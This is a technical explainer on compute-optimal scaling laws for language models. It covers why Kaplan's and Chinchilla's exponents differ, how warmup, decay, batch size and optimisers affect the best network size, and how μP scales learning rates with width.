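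When Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter, the exponent fell to 0.602. They checked the rule on a network of 108 million parameters trained on about 2.1 billion tokens. Warmups from a quarter to eight times the rule's length gave losses between 3.528 and 3.546. A warmup of sixteen times the rule's length, slightly longer than Kaplan's, took up most of the run and gave a loss of 3.586.

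Porian's team next corrected the learning-rate decay, the fault that Hoffmann's team had suspected. Kaplan's cosine schedule spanned 131 billion tokens, but the best networks at these budgets trained on at most 10 billion, by which point the schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 per cent. Kaplan's compute comparisons therefore had effectively no decay. Porian's team trained a new run for each network and budget, with a cosine that fell to 1 per cent of the peak learning rate exactly when the compute ran out. This doubled the compute needed for the experiment and lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571.

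With 524,288 tokens in every batch, the best networks at the smallest budgets train for only a few hundred steps. Smaller batches give more steps from the same text, but they need a different learning rate and a different β2, a setting of the optimiser AdamW. AdamW divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients (the gradient measures how the error changes as the parameter changes). β2 sets how many steps the average covers, roughly 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Gradients from small batches are noisier, so the average has to cover more steps to be reliable. When Porian's team tried small batches with β2 left at 0.95, the results were poor.

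"Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models" used 642 short training runs on six network sizes, up to 221 million parameters, to fit power laws for the best batch size and learning rate. Those laws set the batch size and learning rate for all 16 networks. The 5-million-parameter network got batches of about 41,000 tokens, a thirteenth of Kaplan's, and the 901-million-parameter one got about 1.3 million. With these settings and a constant learning rate after warmup, the best network size grew as the training budget to the power 0.497. Extended to Chinchilla's budget, the fitted law gives a size within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's. The settings were tuned only on RefinedWeb, and on OpenWebText2 they gave an exponent of 0.518.

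The last row of the table replaces the decay with tuning, so its exponent is best compared with the 0.602 above it. By that comparison, the output layer accounts for 0.13 of the total fall of 0.34, the warmup for 0.10 and the tuning for 0.11, though these shares depend on the order of the corrections. When Porian and colleagues tuned the settings but put back the long warmup and the uncounted output layer, they got 0.717, very close to Kaplan's adjusted 0.73. This suggests that Kaplan's formula for the batch size worked as intended and that the other two faults remained.

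The long warmup and the large batches each raised the best loss at small compute budgets by up to half a unit, while leaving the output layer out of the compute count made those budgets look smaller than they were. The two errors almost cancel, so the Kaplan recipe's curve of best loss against compute nearly coincides with the curve from fully tuned networks. This helps to explain why nobody noticed sooner that the recommended sizes were wrong, since a check of the law's loss predictions would have passed.

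### Why decay lowered the loss and left the best size alone

Learning-rate decay lowered the best loss substantially in these experiments, and by more as the budget grew. Hoffmann's team was right that a schedule that doesn't match the length of the training run gives a worse network.

The best size, though, depends on how networks compare at the same compute. If decay lowers the loss of every network by the same amount at a given budget, the isoFLOP curve drops but its minimum stays at the same N. The best size changes only if decay helps some sizes more than others, and the exponent changes only if the best size shifts by a larger factor at some budgets than at others. The measured change of 0.03 indicates that this happened to a small extent. Zhao and Ren (2026) prove a more general result in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*: if the loss is any increasing function of A/N^α + B/D^β, the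 best size still grows as C^(β/(α+β)).

Hoffmann's explanation was partly right if it meant that the learning-rate schedule as a whole caused the discrepancy, because the schedule includes the warmup, and the warmup did distort the exponent. Porian and colleagues considered this reading and rejected it, because Hoffmann's supporting test varied only the decay and later researchers took the claim to be about the decay. I think that is fair as history, but on either reading, a schedule made for a long run distorts comparisons between short ones, mostly through its warmup.

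A constant learning rate also takes less compute. It doesn't depend on when training will stop, so a single run can supply losses at many budgets, as Kaplan's runs did. Since a constant rate gives the same exponent as a decaying one, researchers who want only the best network size can save about half the compute by using it, but reaching the lowest loss still requires the decay.

The study's largest training budgets are far below those of the Chinchilla experiments. All three faults shrink as networks grow, so correcting them matters most to people who extrapolate from small runs. Porian's team also tuned every network's settings at 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which could have biased the results toward that ratio. To check, they used losses recorded partway through those runs to estimate the exponent with ideal settings at each ratio. It moved by less than 0.032, away from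 Kaplan's value.

The effect of text quality is still unclear. Researchers at DeepSeek had measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text, but Porian's team got 0.518 on the same dataset. Porian's team suspects that DeepSeek's runs repeated data, because the dataset is small for the compute used, but did not test this.

### Can the missing parameters explain it alone?

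Pearce and Song (2024) gave a simpler explanation in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, with hardly any model training. They argued that most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50 comes from leaving out the vocabulary table, combined with the small size of Kaplan's networks.

Their argument starts from the shape of a transformer. If the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, the parameters in the layers grow as the cube of the width, while the table grows only in proportion to it. The total is then

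N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

where N leaves out the table, as in the Kaplan study. Fitting this to the Chinchilla networks gives ω ≈ 47,500. The table and the rest are equal at about 10 million parameters each, and below that the table dominates.

For very small networks, N_total is close to ωN^(1/3). The capacity term A/N_total^α in the Chinchilla law therefore shrinks only as N^(−α/3), so α/3 replaces α in the formula for the exponent. With the refitted constants, the exponent is β/(α+β) = 0.51 for large networks, close to Chinchilla's, and β/(α/3+β) = 0.76 for very small ones, close to Kaplan's. The same law of loss thus produces both exponents if one counts parameters as Kaplan did.

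Pearce and Song then simulated a Kaplan study. They used the Chinchilla law to generate training curves for 20 networks with between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters, not counting the embedding table, and fitted a power law to the best network size at each training budget. The exponent was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five real networks, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, on passages of only 16 tokens. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the table.

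They also compared training schemes. Using one learning rate for all sizes, with no decay, gave an exponent of 0.58, and using the best rate for each size lowered it to 0.49. Adding a single cosine decay per network, which they took to be Kaplan's scheme, gave 0.46. Hoffmann's scheme, with a separate decay for each of several budgets, gave 0.49. So going from Kaplan's scheme to Hoffmann's slightly raised the exponent, whereas it should have fallen if Hoffmann's explanation were right.

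Both studies find that the uncounted embedding table matters a lot, that learning-rate decay is unnecessary for recovering an exponent of about one half, and that using one learning rate for all network sizes raises the exponent. They disagree on whether the table is enough to explain Kaplan's higher exponent, partly because Pearce and Song started from the adjusted 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88, which includes the effect of the batch size.

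The effect of the warmup is still unclear. If leaving out the embedding table gives 0.74 to 0.78 by itself, a long warmup should have had no effect, yet in Porian's runs shortening it lowered the exponent by 0.10. I put more weight on Porian's result because it comes from trained networks at about Kaplan's scale, with roughly a thousand times the compute of Pearce and Song's experiments. Pearce and Song's simulation also includes networks of under a thousand parameters, where nearly all of them are in the table, and its result depends on how many such networks go into the fit. It shows that Kaplan's counting could have produced an exponent near 0.73 by itself, but not that it did. Pearce and Song list the warmup and the optimiser settings among the differences that probably had smaller effects.

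### Real drift and frozen settings

Under both explanations, there is one true exponent and Kaplan's experiments missed it. The exponent could instead change with compute, in which case studies at small and large compute would disagree even if everyone tuned perfectly. Zhao and Ren work out how to distinguish a changing exponent from a fixed one that was measured wrongly.

Real drift occurs when the loss has several parts that shrink at different rates. Suppose a network learns some sources in the training text quickly and others slowly. With little text, the quickly learned sources still contribute much of the data term, and β is effectively high. With more text, the slow sources dominate and β falls. If β fell from 0.40 to 0.30 with α at 0.35, the exponent β/(α+β) would fall from 0.53 to 0.46, and the best allocation would shift towards more tokens. A mixture of fast and slow parts in the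 capacity term has the opposite effect, because it lowers α as networks grow and so raises the exponent.

Frozen settings produce an apparent change where there may be none. Take a single setting, such as the learning rate, that researchers tune at one network size and one number of tokens and then keep for all the others. Near the tuned point, the extra loss is about

½ × h × (x₀ − x*)²

where x₀ is the frozen value, x* is the best value for the network and token count in question, and h measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of x*. The penalty is zero at the tuned point and grows as x* moves away from it. This extra curvature changes the slope of the line through the best sizes. If the true exponent is one half, the slope comes out too high when x* changes more with a doubling of the tokens than with a doubling of the parameters, and too low in the reverse case.

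Holding a setting fixed can therefore bias the exponent in either direction, and theory alone cannot determine which. The formula also holds only near the tuned point. Kaplan's warmup was longer than some entire training runs, which is far from that point, so the formula can describe the kind of error but not its size.

Zhao and Ren tested the idea on the 245 Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from the published plot. They pretended that only the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters were available, fitted a law to those, and compared it with a fit that included the larger networks. They also used each fitted line to pick a run at each of the four highest levels of compute, and measured how much worse it was than the best run there:

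| Runs and formula used for the fit | Exponent | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters, power law | 0.671 | 0.091 |
| The same, without runs whose loss exceeds 3.15 | 0.557 | 0.039 |
| The same restricted runs, curved formula | 0.529 | 0.071 |
| All sizes, without runs whose loss exceeds 3.15 | 0.484 | 0.035 |

Dropping 16 runs lowered the exponent by 0.11 and more than halved the extra loss. The curved formula gave an exponent closer to the reference but led to worse choices of run than the trimmed power law. It did better when Zhao and Ren chose runs directly from its predicted losses, with an average extra loss of 0.007 against 0.014.

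The high first figure is consistent with frozen settings, as Zhao and Ren say, but the test is weak. The recovered data contain only each run's size, token count and loss, so without the learning rates and schedules they had to treat a high loss as a sign of bad settings. A high loss can also come from training a large network on very few tokens, where the Chinchilla formula itself fits badly. The 16 dropped runs probably include most of the outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues had removed. Hoffmann's team also matched the schedule to the length of each run and adjusted the learning rate by size, so their runs are less likely than Kaplan's to suffer from frozen settings.

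The remaining gap between 0.557, from the smaller networks, and 0.484, from all of them, could be drift or bias. Drift is plausible because the Chinchilla networks trained on a mixture of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia, the sort of data for which the theory predicts a falling exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues also took the bend in their results as a sign that even smaller networks might be best at large budgets. To separate drift from bias, someone would have to retune the settings at each network size and budget and see whether the exponent still falls.

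## How do steps, batch size and schedule limit a large network?

With the same compute, a network ten times larger can train on only a tenth as many tokens. If the batch size stays the same, it also makes a tenth as many updates, and training may end before a learning-rate schedule designed for a longer run is complete. The Chinchilla law accounts only for the reduction in tokens. Having fewer updates and an unsuitable schedule raises the loss further, though engineers can partly fix both without more compute.

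### A run that ends in its warmup

With a small budget of N × D = 10¹⁸ and Kaplan's batch of 524,288 tokens, a network with 100 million parameters trains on 10 billion tokens in about 19,000 steps. A network with 1 billion parameters trains on 1 billion tokens in about 1,900 steps.

The larger network stops training during Kaplan's 3,000-step warmup, at 64 per cent of the peak learning rate. The smaller one finishes the warmup and trains for another 16,000 steps close to the peak. Neither trains long enough to get a useful decay from a cosine schedule planned for 250,000 steps.

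The refitted Chinchilla law, which describes networks with reasonable settings, gives a best size of about 200 million parameters. It gives losses of 3.07 for the smaller network and 3.24 for the larger. The larger network's loss would therefore be 0.17 higher because of the lack of text alone, and Kaplan's batch size and schedule would widen the gap.

A smaller batch would give the larger network more steps but noisier ones, so cutting the batch helps only up to a point.

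### Critical batch size

The number of steps K and the number of tokens D that a network needs to reach a given loss both depend on the batch size. With very large batches, the gradient estimate is already nearly exact and extra tokens add little, so K approaches a minimum, Kmin. With very small batches, almost every token contributes something new, and D approaches its own minimum, Dmin. Kaplan and colleagues connected the two extremes with a formula from earlier work on large batches:

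(K/Kmin − 1)(D/Dmin − 1) = 1

The critical batch size, Mcrit, is Dmin/Kmin. Since D is K times the batch size M, the formula is equivalent to this pair:

K = Kmin × (1 + Mcrit/M)

D = Dmin × (1 + M/Mcrit)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of both steps and tokens. At ten times that size, it takes only 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum tokens. A company with plenty of processors may accept the extra tokens because large batches spread easily over many chips and the run finishes sooner, but this is a poor choice for a network that is already short of tokens.

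Kaplan's team found that the critical batch size depends on the loss and hardly at all on the network's size. Their fit, 2 × 10⁸ tokens divided by roughly the 4.8th power of the loss, gives about 94,000 tokens at a loss of 5, 270,000 at a loss of 4 and 1.1 million at a loss of 3. A batch of 524,288 tokens is therefore above the critical size until the loss falls to about 3.5. Training any network at this batch size wastes tokens early on, but a run of 1,900 steps may waste them from start to finish.

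The Kaplan law for plentiful text depends on Kmin, so it can take the critical batch size into account. It gives losses of about 3.2 and 3.9 for the two networks above, a gap of 0.7, compared with 0.17 under the Chinchilla law. The comparison is rough because the two laws were fitted to different text, and because Kaplan's formula doesn't hold early in training, where the larger network probably still is. The wider gap under the Kaplan law is what one would expect if too few updates hurt the larger network more than the shortage of text does.

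In experiments with AdamW, the best batch size grows with the token budget. This contradicts the critical-batch formula, which implies that the smallest possible batch is best for a limited supply of text, because the text required (D) is lowest when the batch size (M) is lowest.

### The three-term law

The law that Schaipp proposed, with its separate terms for batch size and steps, does allow for a best batch size:

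L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

M is the batch size in tokens, and C is a fitted constant, not compute. The batch term is the loss from noisy updates, and the steps term is the loss from too few updates. Schaipp fitted the law to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps, using the best learning rate for each. The data came from a public collection of training runs for models with 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters.

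With a fixed number of tokens, K = D/M, so a larger batch shrinks the batch term and enlarges the steps term. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best batch:

M* = (βB/γC)^(1/(β+γ)) × D^(γ/(β+γ)) ≈ 0.667 × D^0.566

The formula for the best batch size does not include the network's size, N, so two networks that train on the same text should use the same batch size. At fixed compute, a network ten times larger trains on a tenth of the tokens, so its best batch is 3.7 times smaller. It then takes 2.7 times fewer steps than the smaller network, rather than the ten times fewer it would take with the same batch size.

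For the two networks in the example, the fitted law gives:

| | 100 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Best batch, in tokens | 305,000 | 83,000 |
| Steps with the best batch | 33,000 | 12,000 |
| Extra loss with a batch of 524,288 | 0.005 | 0.08 |

Kaplan's batch of 524,288 tokens barely raises the smaller network's loss but raises the larger one's by about 0.08, even if the learning rate is tuned for both. Schaipp's rule of thumb is that the largest batch that wastes at most 5 per cent of the compute is about four times the smallest. Kaplan's batch is probably within that range for the smaller network, at 1.7 times the best size, but outside it for the larger one, at 6.3 times. Three other published rules put the best batch for the larger network between 80,000 and 175,000 tokens (assuming passages of 2,048 tokens), so Kaplan's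 is far too large by all three.

The form of the law comes from optimisation theory, where mathematicians prove upper bounds on how far training can end from a solution. Shulgin, von Rütte and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory*, started from such a bound for a family of optimisers that includes Muon (described below) and a simplified version of Adam, the optimiser behind AdamW. One part of the bound shrinks as the learning rate times the number of steps grows, since a run that moves too little never arrives. Another part grows with the learning rate, because large updates overshoot. A third is the noise, which shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size. With the best learning rate, the total is proportional to

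1/√K + 1/√b

where b is the batch size. At a fixed batch, the noise part sets a floor that no amount of training removes. At a fixed token budget the best batch grows as the square root of the budget, close to the fitted 0.566.

The theory explains why there are separate batch and steps terms better than it predicts their size. Schaipp's fitted exponents are 0.139 for the batch and 0.182 for the steps, far below one half. Shulgin's analysis holds the network's size fixed, so it doesn't cover the capacity term. The bound is on the size of the gradient, which translates into loss only under further assumptions.

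Shulgin and colleagues also tested different constant learning rates on a transformer with 160 million parameters. After 5 billion tokens, the best rate was 0.001 with 32 passages per batch, 0.003 with 128 and 0.01 with 512. Anyone who shrinks the batch to give a large network more steps therefore has to lower its learning rate, or the network may do worse than before.

The three-term law is more reliable for choosing a batch size than for choosing a network size. On the first collection of runs, the fitted E is almost zero, which is impossible for real text. On a second collection, E is 0.26 and the capacity exponent α is 0.29, compared with 0.13 on the first. When Schaipp reduced the law to the Chinchilla form by assuming the best batch size, the exponent for tokens was 0.079, but fitting the Chinchilla form directly to the same runs gave 0.336. The reduced and directly fitted versions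 recommend similar network sizes only over a narrow range of compute.

The batch rule holds despite these problems. Penalising very small values of E raised E to 0.73 and hardly changed the best batch size. A fit to only two batch sizes for each network and token budget (28 per cent of the runs) gave an exponent of 0.555. But the predicted losses are inaccurate at the smallest and largest token budgets, so the 0.08 in the table is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

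### Cosine, constant and warmup-stable-decay

Three kinds of learning-rate schedule are common. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives the formula for cosine decay after the warmup:

rate = min + ½ × (peak − min) × (1 + cos(π × p))

Here p runs from 0 at the end of the warmup to 1 at the planned end of training. A constant schedule stays at the peak learning rate. Warmup-stable-decay (WSD) is the plateau schedule with a final decay.

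The cosine formula contains the planned number of steps. Stopping early leaves the learning rate too high, as in Kaplan's comparisons. A network that resumes training after its cosine has finished does worse than one whose cosine had the right length from the start, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025). With WSD, the decay can begin at any point in the stable phase (*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, 2026), so the same run can be used for several budgets.

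The decay usually lowers the loss by a few per cent. In *Don't Pay Attention* (2025), a network design called Avey reached 3.218 with a cosine and 3.308 with a constant rate at the same peak, although the constant-rate version scored slightly better on benchmarks. *IMU-1* (2026) compared five schedules:

| Schedule | Training loss |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 3.125 |
| WSD with no decay | 3.188 |
| WSD, last 10 per cent decaying | 3.234 |
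| WSD, last 20 per cent decaying | 3.125 |
| WSD, last 30 per cent decaying | 3.172 |

*IMU-1* explains these results by suggesting that a 10 per cent decay is too short and a 30 per cent decay may be too long. But the 10 per cent decay did worse than no decay, and a decay that was only too short should still have done better. Differences of about 0.05 between these runs may therefore be noise. All five losses are multiples of 1/64, which looks like rounding, so the exact tie between cosine and the 20 per cent decay could hide a small difference.

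The constant learning rate raised the loss by 0.09 in the Avey comparison and by 0.06 in *IMU-1*. By the refitted Chinchilla law, a network of the best size would need very roughly 30 to 40 per cent more compute to lower its loss by that much in this range. A schedule that fits the run avoids the increase without extra compute.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a series of Japanese and English language models, compared the WSD and cosine schedules on a small stand-in network before the main runs, and WSD did better. In runs of 100,000 steps, WSD with a 20,000-step decay reached a lower final loss than cosine. In runs of 500,000 steps (about 2 trillion tokens), WSD with a long decay beat cosine on loss and on tests in both languages. The length of the decay mattered much more than whether the learning rate ended at zero or at a small positive value.

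Setting the decay as a number of steps would be a mistake when comparing networks at fixed compute. A decay of 20,000 steps is a fifth of a 100,000-step run but about ten times as long as the whole run of the billion-parameter network in the example. If the decay were instead set to 20 per cent of each run, it would cover the last 380 steps of that network's training.

Researchers who only want to compare networks can omit the learning-rate decay, as Porian and colleagues did. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) dropped the warmup as well. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that a constant learning rate followed by a short cooldown scales as predictably as a cosine schedule. A scaling study can therefore keep the benefit of decay and still reuse one long run by adding a separate cooldown for each training budget.

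### When training time is the bottleneck

The Chinchilla and three-term laws add their terms together, so they predict that more parameters always help a little, even in a network that has hardly begun to train. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead takes only the largest term. It treats a text as a long list of patterns, ordered from most to least common, whose frequencies fall as a power of their rank. In this model, training learns the common patterns first and works down the list, and the loss above the floor is the total frequency of the patterns it has not reached.

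The network's size, the amount of text and the number of steps each limit how far down the list training can get, and the tightest limit decides the loss. When text is plentiful, only size and steps matter:

L − E ≈ the larger of A/N^a and G/K^g

where A, G, a and g are constants. A network starts out limited by training time. Its loss falls with each step at a rate that doesn't depend on its size, until it reaches the capacity term and levels off.

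Two networks trained for the same number of steps therefore have the same loss until the smaller one levels off, after which the larger one has lower loss. At equal compute, the larger network has higher loss at first because it has taken fewer steps. If it is r times larger, it matches the smaller network once it has taken as many steps as the smaller one took to level off. The compute this takes, called the crossover budget, is r times what the smaller network used to level off. For example, if a network levels off after 10¹⁸ operations, one ten times larger matches it at 10¹⁹.

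Real loss curves bend gradually, so the true crossover is less sharp, and a network usually gains something from extra parameters before capacity clearly limits it. The model has also had only limited testing. Zou and colleagues checked it on an artificial classification task with 1,000 possible tokens, where the measured limits moved as the theory predicts.

They also propose that the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws are both correct, Kaplan's for runs limited by size and steps and Chinchilla's for runs limited by size and text. Their own results don't support this. The exponents from their experiments imply that the best size grows as C^0.38 when steps are the limit and as C^0.56 when text is, so Kaplan's exponent should be the smaller of the two. In the published laws it is the larger, at 0.73 compared with about 0.50 for Chinchilla. The long warmup and the uncounted output layer remain the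 better explanation for Kaplan's exponent.

Theories of simpler problems give some support to adding the terms. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) analyses gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss, where more adjustable directions represent a larger network. The final loss is the sum of a floor, a part that depends only on size, and a part that depends on the number of steps, K. At first, the steps part is the same for every size and falls as a power of K. It later falls exponentially, but the number of steps needed to reach that stage grows as a power of the network's size, so a larger network takes more steps to finish training.

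*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) derives two stages for transformers in the reverse order. Error falls exponentially while compute is the limit, then slowly, as a power law, once data are the limit. The proof assumes that the parameters barely move from their starting values, which is not how language models learn in practice. In all of these theories, training time can limit a network before its size does, but the shape of the curve differs between them, and that shape determines where the crossover lies.

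### How the optimiser changes the limit

Several newer optimisers aim to make more progress per step, which should help most where steps and tokens are scarce. Muon adjusts each update matrix so that it changes the network about equally in every direction. Scion, a related optimiser, also limits the size of each update. Shampoo and SOAP rescale the updates using running statistics of the gradients across the rows and columns of each matrix.

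Volkova and colleagues trained networks of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with AdamW and these four optimisers, in more than 250 runs. A separate Chinchilla law for each optimiser proved unstable. For AdamW, the constant A was 4,966 with an error of 4,612. They therefore kept AdamW's constants for every optimiser and fitted two multipliers, one for parameters and one for tokens:

L = E + A/(ρ_N × N)^α + B/(ρ_D × D)^β

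A ρ_D of 2 means that an optimiser gets as much out of each token as AdamW gets out of two. The results for two families of networks, each on its own dataset, were:

| Optimiser | ρ_D, OLMo-style networks | ρ_D, LLaMA-style networks |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1 | 1 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 |

The multiplier for parameters stayed between 0.95 and 1.02, so changing the optimiser has about the same effect as adding training text. This moves the bottom of the isoFLOP curve, and by the refitted Chinchilla exponents, a ρ_D of 2.08 makes the best size about 1.5 times larger. In the earlier example with N × D = 10²⁰, the 10-billion-parameter network did worse than the 1-billion one by 0.07. With Muon's higher ρ_D for both, they would be almost level, and with SOAP's the larger would do better.

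That example extrapolates far beyond the data, because all of Volkova's runs had at least 30 tokens per parameter and the 10-billion-parameter network has one. Some of these optimisers also take longer per step. When Volkova and colleagues measured running time on eight Nvidia H100 processors, SOAP's advantage in the OLMo-style networks fell from 2.57 to 1.44. Muon's fell to 1.01, although its parameter multiplier rose to 1.22.

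It is less clear whether Muon's advantage stays the same as networks and budgets grow. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), the best loss with AdamW, Muon and a variant of Muon fell as about C^−0.05, where C is training compute. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the variant. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that Muon's advantage shrank at larger scale, while the gain from the paper's own optimiser, ADANA, grew to about 40 per cent.

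A larger exponent relating loss to network size would matter more than a constant saving, because the advantage would grow with every doubling in size. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, looked for a larger exponent in a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. They varied the number of these weights from 25 to 5,000 and gave the iterative optimisers 2,000 steps at every size. On data meant to resemble natural language, the loss fell with size N as N^−0.12 for plain gradient descent, N^−0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and N^−0.31 for a stand-in for Muon.

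Much of that difference may come from unfinished training. Ramani and Jain compared each result with the best solution that the same network could represent. Gradient descent ended about 3.6 per cent above that solution on easier data with 1,000 weights, and about 86 per cent above it on the language-like data with 5,000 weights. Gradient descent's low exponent therefore partly measures how far the larger networks still were from their best solutions after 2,000 steps, and Ramani and Jain describe the results as finite-budget scaling. The experiment is good evidence that a slow optimiser can leave much of a large network's capacity unused, but weak evidence that Muon would change the exponent for networks that have trained for long enough.

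*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that, in a language model of about 100 million parameters, loss falls more steeply with more tokens under Muon than under SGD, the plain method without AdamW's rescaling. Each batch held about a million tokens and the text had 10 billion, so no run was longer than about 9,500 steps. Both optimisers had the same seven learning rates to choose from, up to 0.008. SGD often needs much higher rates, so it may have had both too few steps and too low a learning rate.

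The difference in exponents disappears in a toy model with careful tuning. In *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026) trained a single output layer with seven optimisers, including SGD, Adam and Muon. Within a single run, the loss fell at a different rate for each optimiser. But when they chose the best learning rate and batch size for each token budget D, the loss fell as about D^−1/3 for all seven. Cosine decay and WSD lowered the loss by 30 to 60 per cent without changing the exponent, as long as the peak learning rate stayed within 2.5 times the best constant rate.

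The tuning matters because Adam's best learning rate in this model fell as about D^−0.25, while SGD's hardly changed with the budget. A rate tuned for Adam on a long run is therefore too low for a short one, and at fixed compute the larger network always has the shorter run. The exponent of one third is within Chinchilla's range of estimates for the data term, 0.28 to 0.37, although this one-layer model is much simpler than a transformer.

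## Why can a wider or deeper network train worse with a small network's settings?

When a larger network ends with a higher loss than a smaller one after the same number of steps on the same fresh text, the most likely cause is settings copied from a smaller network. The larger network has enough capacity to match the smaller one, since its extra parameters could be set to do nothing, but training failed to find a solution at least that good.

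The width of a transformer, n, is how many numbers it carries for each token from one layer to the next, and the depth, L, is how many layers it has. Increasing either adds terms to sums inside the network, and a single update changes all of those terms.

### How width multiplies an update

A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products to get its activation. At the start of training the weights are random, so many of the products cancel and the sum grows only as √n. The usual initialisation therefore draws each weight with a variance of 1/n, which makes a typical weight about 1/√n and a typical activation about 1 at every width. Most software combines this initialisation with one learning rate for all layers. Researchers call the combination the standard parameterisation.

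Updates do not cancel in the same way. Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so its first step moves every weight by about the learning rate η, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. The gradient of a weight is the input it multiplies times an error signal that all the unit's weights share. Each of the n changes therefore pushes the sum in the same direction, and the activation moves by

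shift ≈ η × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ η × n × (average size of an input)

With a learning rate of 0.001 and inputs whose average size is 0.8, one step shifts the activation by about 0.2 at a width of 256, a fifth of its typical starting size. At a width of 4,096, the same step shifts it by about 3.3, more than three times its typical starting size. This shift is 16 times as large, but the relative change in each weight is only 4 times as large, rising from 1.6 per cent of a typical weight in the narrow network to 6.4 per cent in the wide one. The remaining factor of 4 arises because the effects of the weight changes add up instead of partly cancelling.

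Later steps are harder to analyze because each gradient averages over many examples. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the accumulated updates aligned with the inputs in transformers trained with AdamW. The alignment weakened during training but hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches, so the shift should stay roughly proportional to n.

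### Why one learning rate cannot suit every layer

Lowering the learning rate in proportion to the width, by a factor of 16 in the example, steadies the hidden layers but slows learning in the vocabulary table at the input. Looking up a token's row in this table, its embedding, involves no sum over n inputs, so each number in the embedding moves by about η per step at any width. With a sixteenth of the learning rate, the embeddings move a sixteenth as far per step.

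*Tensor Programs V* (2022) measured both effects over the first four Adam steps of transformers of different widths. Under the standard parameterisation, wider networks had larger changes in their output scores and in their attention scores, which set how much each token draws on the others. The embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. Any single learning rate for a wide network is therefore a compromise between scores that overshoot and embeddings that hardly learn.

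In the theory of very wide networks, a learning rate proportional to 1/n leads to lazy training, in which the features stay close to their random starting values and training only changes how the network combines them. In feature learning, by contrast, the activations themselves change substantially.

### The rules of μP

The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, gives each kind of layer its own starting variance and learning rate, so that a step changes activations by about the same amount at every width. For Adam, the rules are:

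| | Embeddings and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance, standard | independent of n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Starting variance, μP | independent of n | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Learning rate, standard | η | η | η |
| Learning rate, μP | η | η/n | η/n |

The hidden learning rate is η/n so that the n changes in the sum above add up to about η. The output weights are smaller because the network's output is also a sum over n activations. Training moves each activation in the last hidden layer in a direction set by its output weights, so the effects of these movements on the output also add up instead of cancelling. If a typical output weight is 1/√n, then n movements of a fixed size shift the output by an amount proportional to √n, which is four times as much at width 4,096 as at 256. With a typical output weight of 1/n, the shift no longer depends on the width.

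Transformers need one more change, to the scaling of attention scores. Each score is a sum of d products, which the standard design divides by √d on the assumption that the products are uncorrelated. Training makes them correlated, so the sum grows in proportion to d, and μP divides by d instead.

Engineers usually measure n relative to a base width at which the two parameterisations are identical. If the base width is 256 and the learning rate there is 0.001, a network of width 4,096 uses a learning rate of 0.001 for its embeddings and 0.0000625 for its hidden and output weights. Plain gradient descent (SGD) needs different rules because the size of its updates depends on the size of the gradients, which changes with width. Under SGD, the embedding rate grows in proportion to n, the hidden rate stays fixed and the output rate falls as 1/n.

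An implementation is easy to get wrong. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called a coordinate check, which takes little compute. You run a few training steps at several widths and compare the typical size of the activations, which should not change with width.

### What happened to wide networks in experiments

*Tensor Programs V* trained fully connected networks on small photographs, with widths from 256 to 8,192. Under the standard parameterisation, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten over that range. The rate that suited the narrowest network made the widest one train very badly or diverge. Under μP, the same learning rate was best at every width.

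The transformers in that study show the reversal more directly. They were all scaled up from the same network at width 128. With a high learning rate and the standard parameterisation, training loss got steadily worse as width increased. With a low rate, wider networks did better, but this pattern broke down at width 2,048. Under μP, wider networks had lower training loss throughout. These experiments reused small datasets, but overfitting can't explain the higher loss, because it would lower the wider networks' training loss.

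A separate test, closer to the case that the scaling laws describe, used four-layer transformers trained on the GPT-3 training text, with widths from 256 to 32,768 and the same settings at every width. Under μP, the wider networks matched or beat the narrower ones at every point except briefly around 100 million tokens. That exception may be noise, since each width was run only once.

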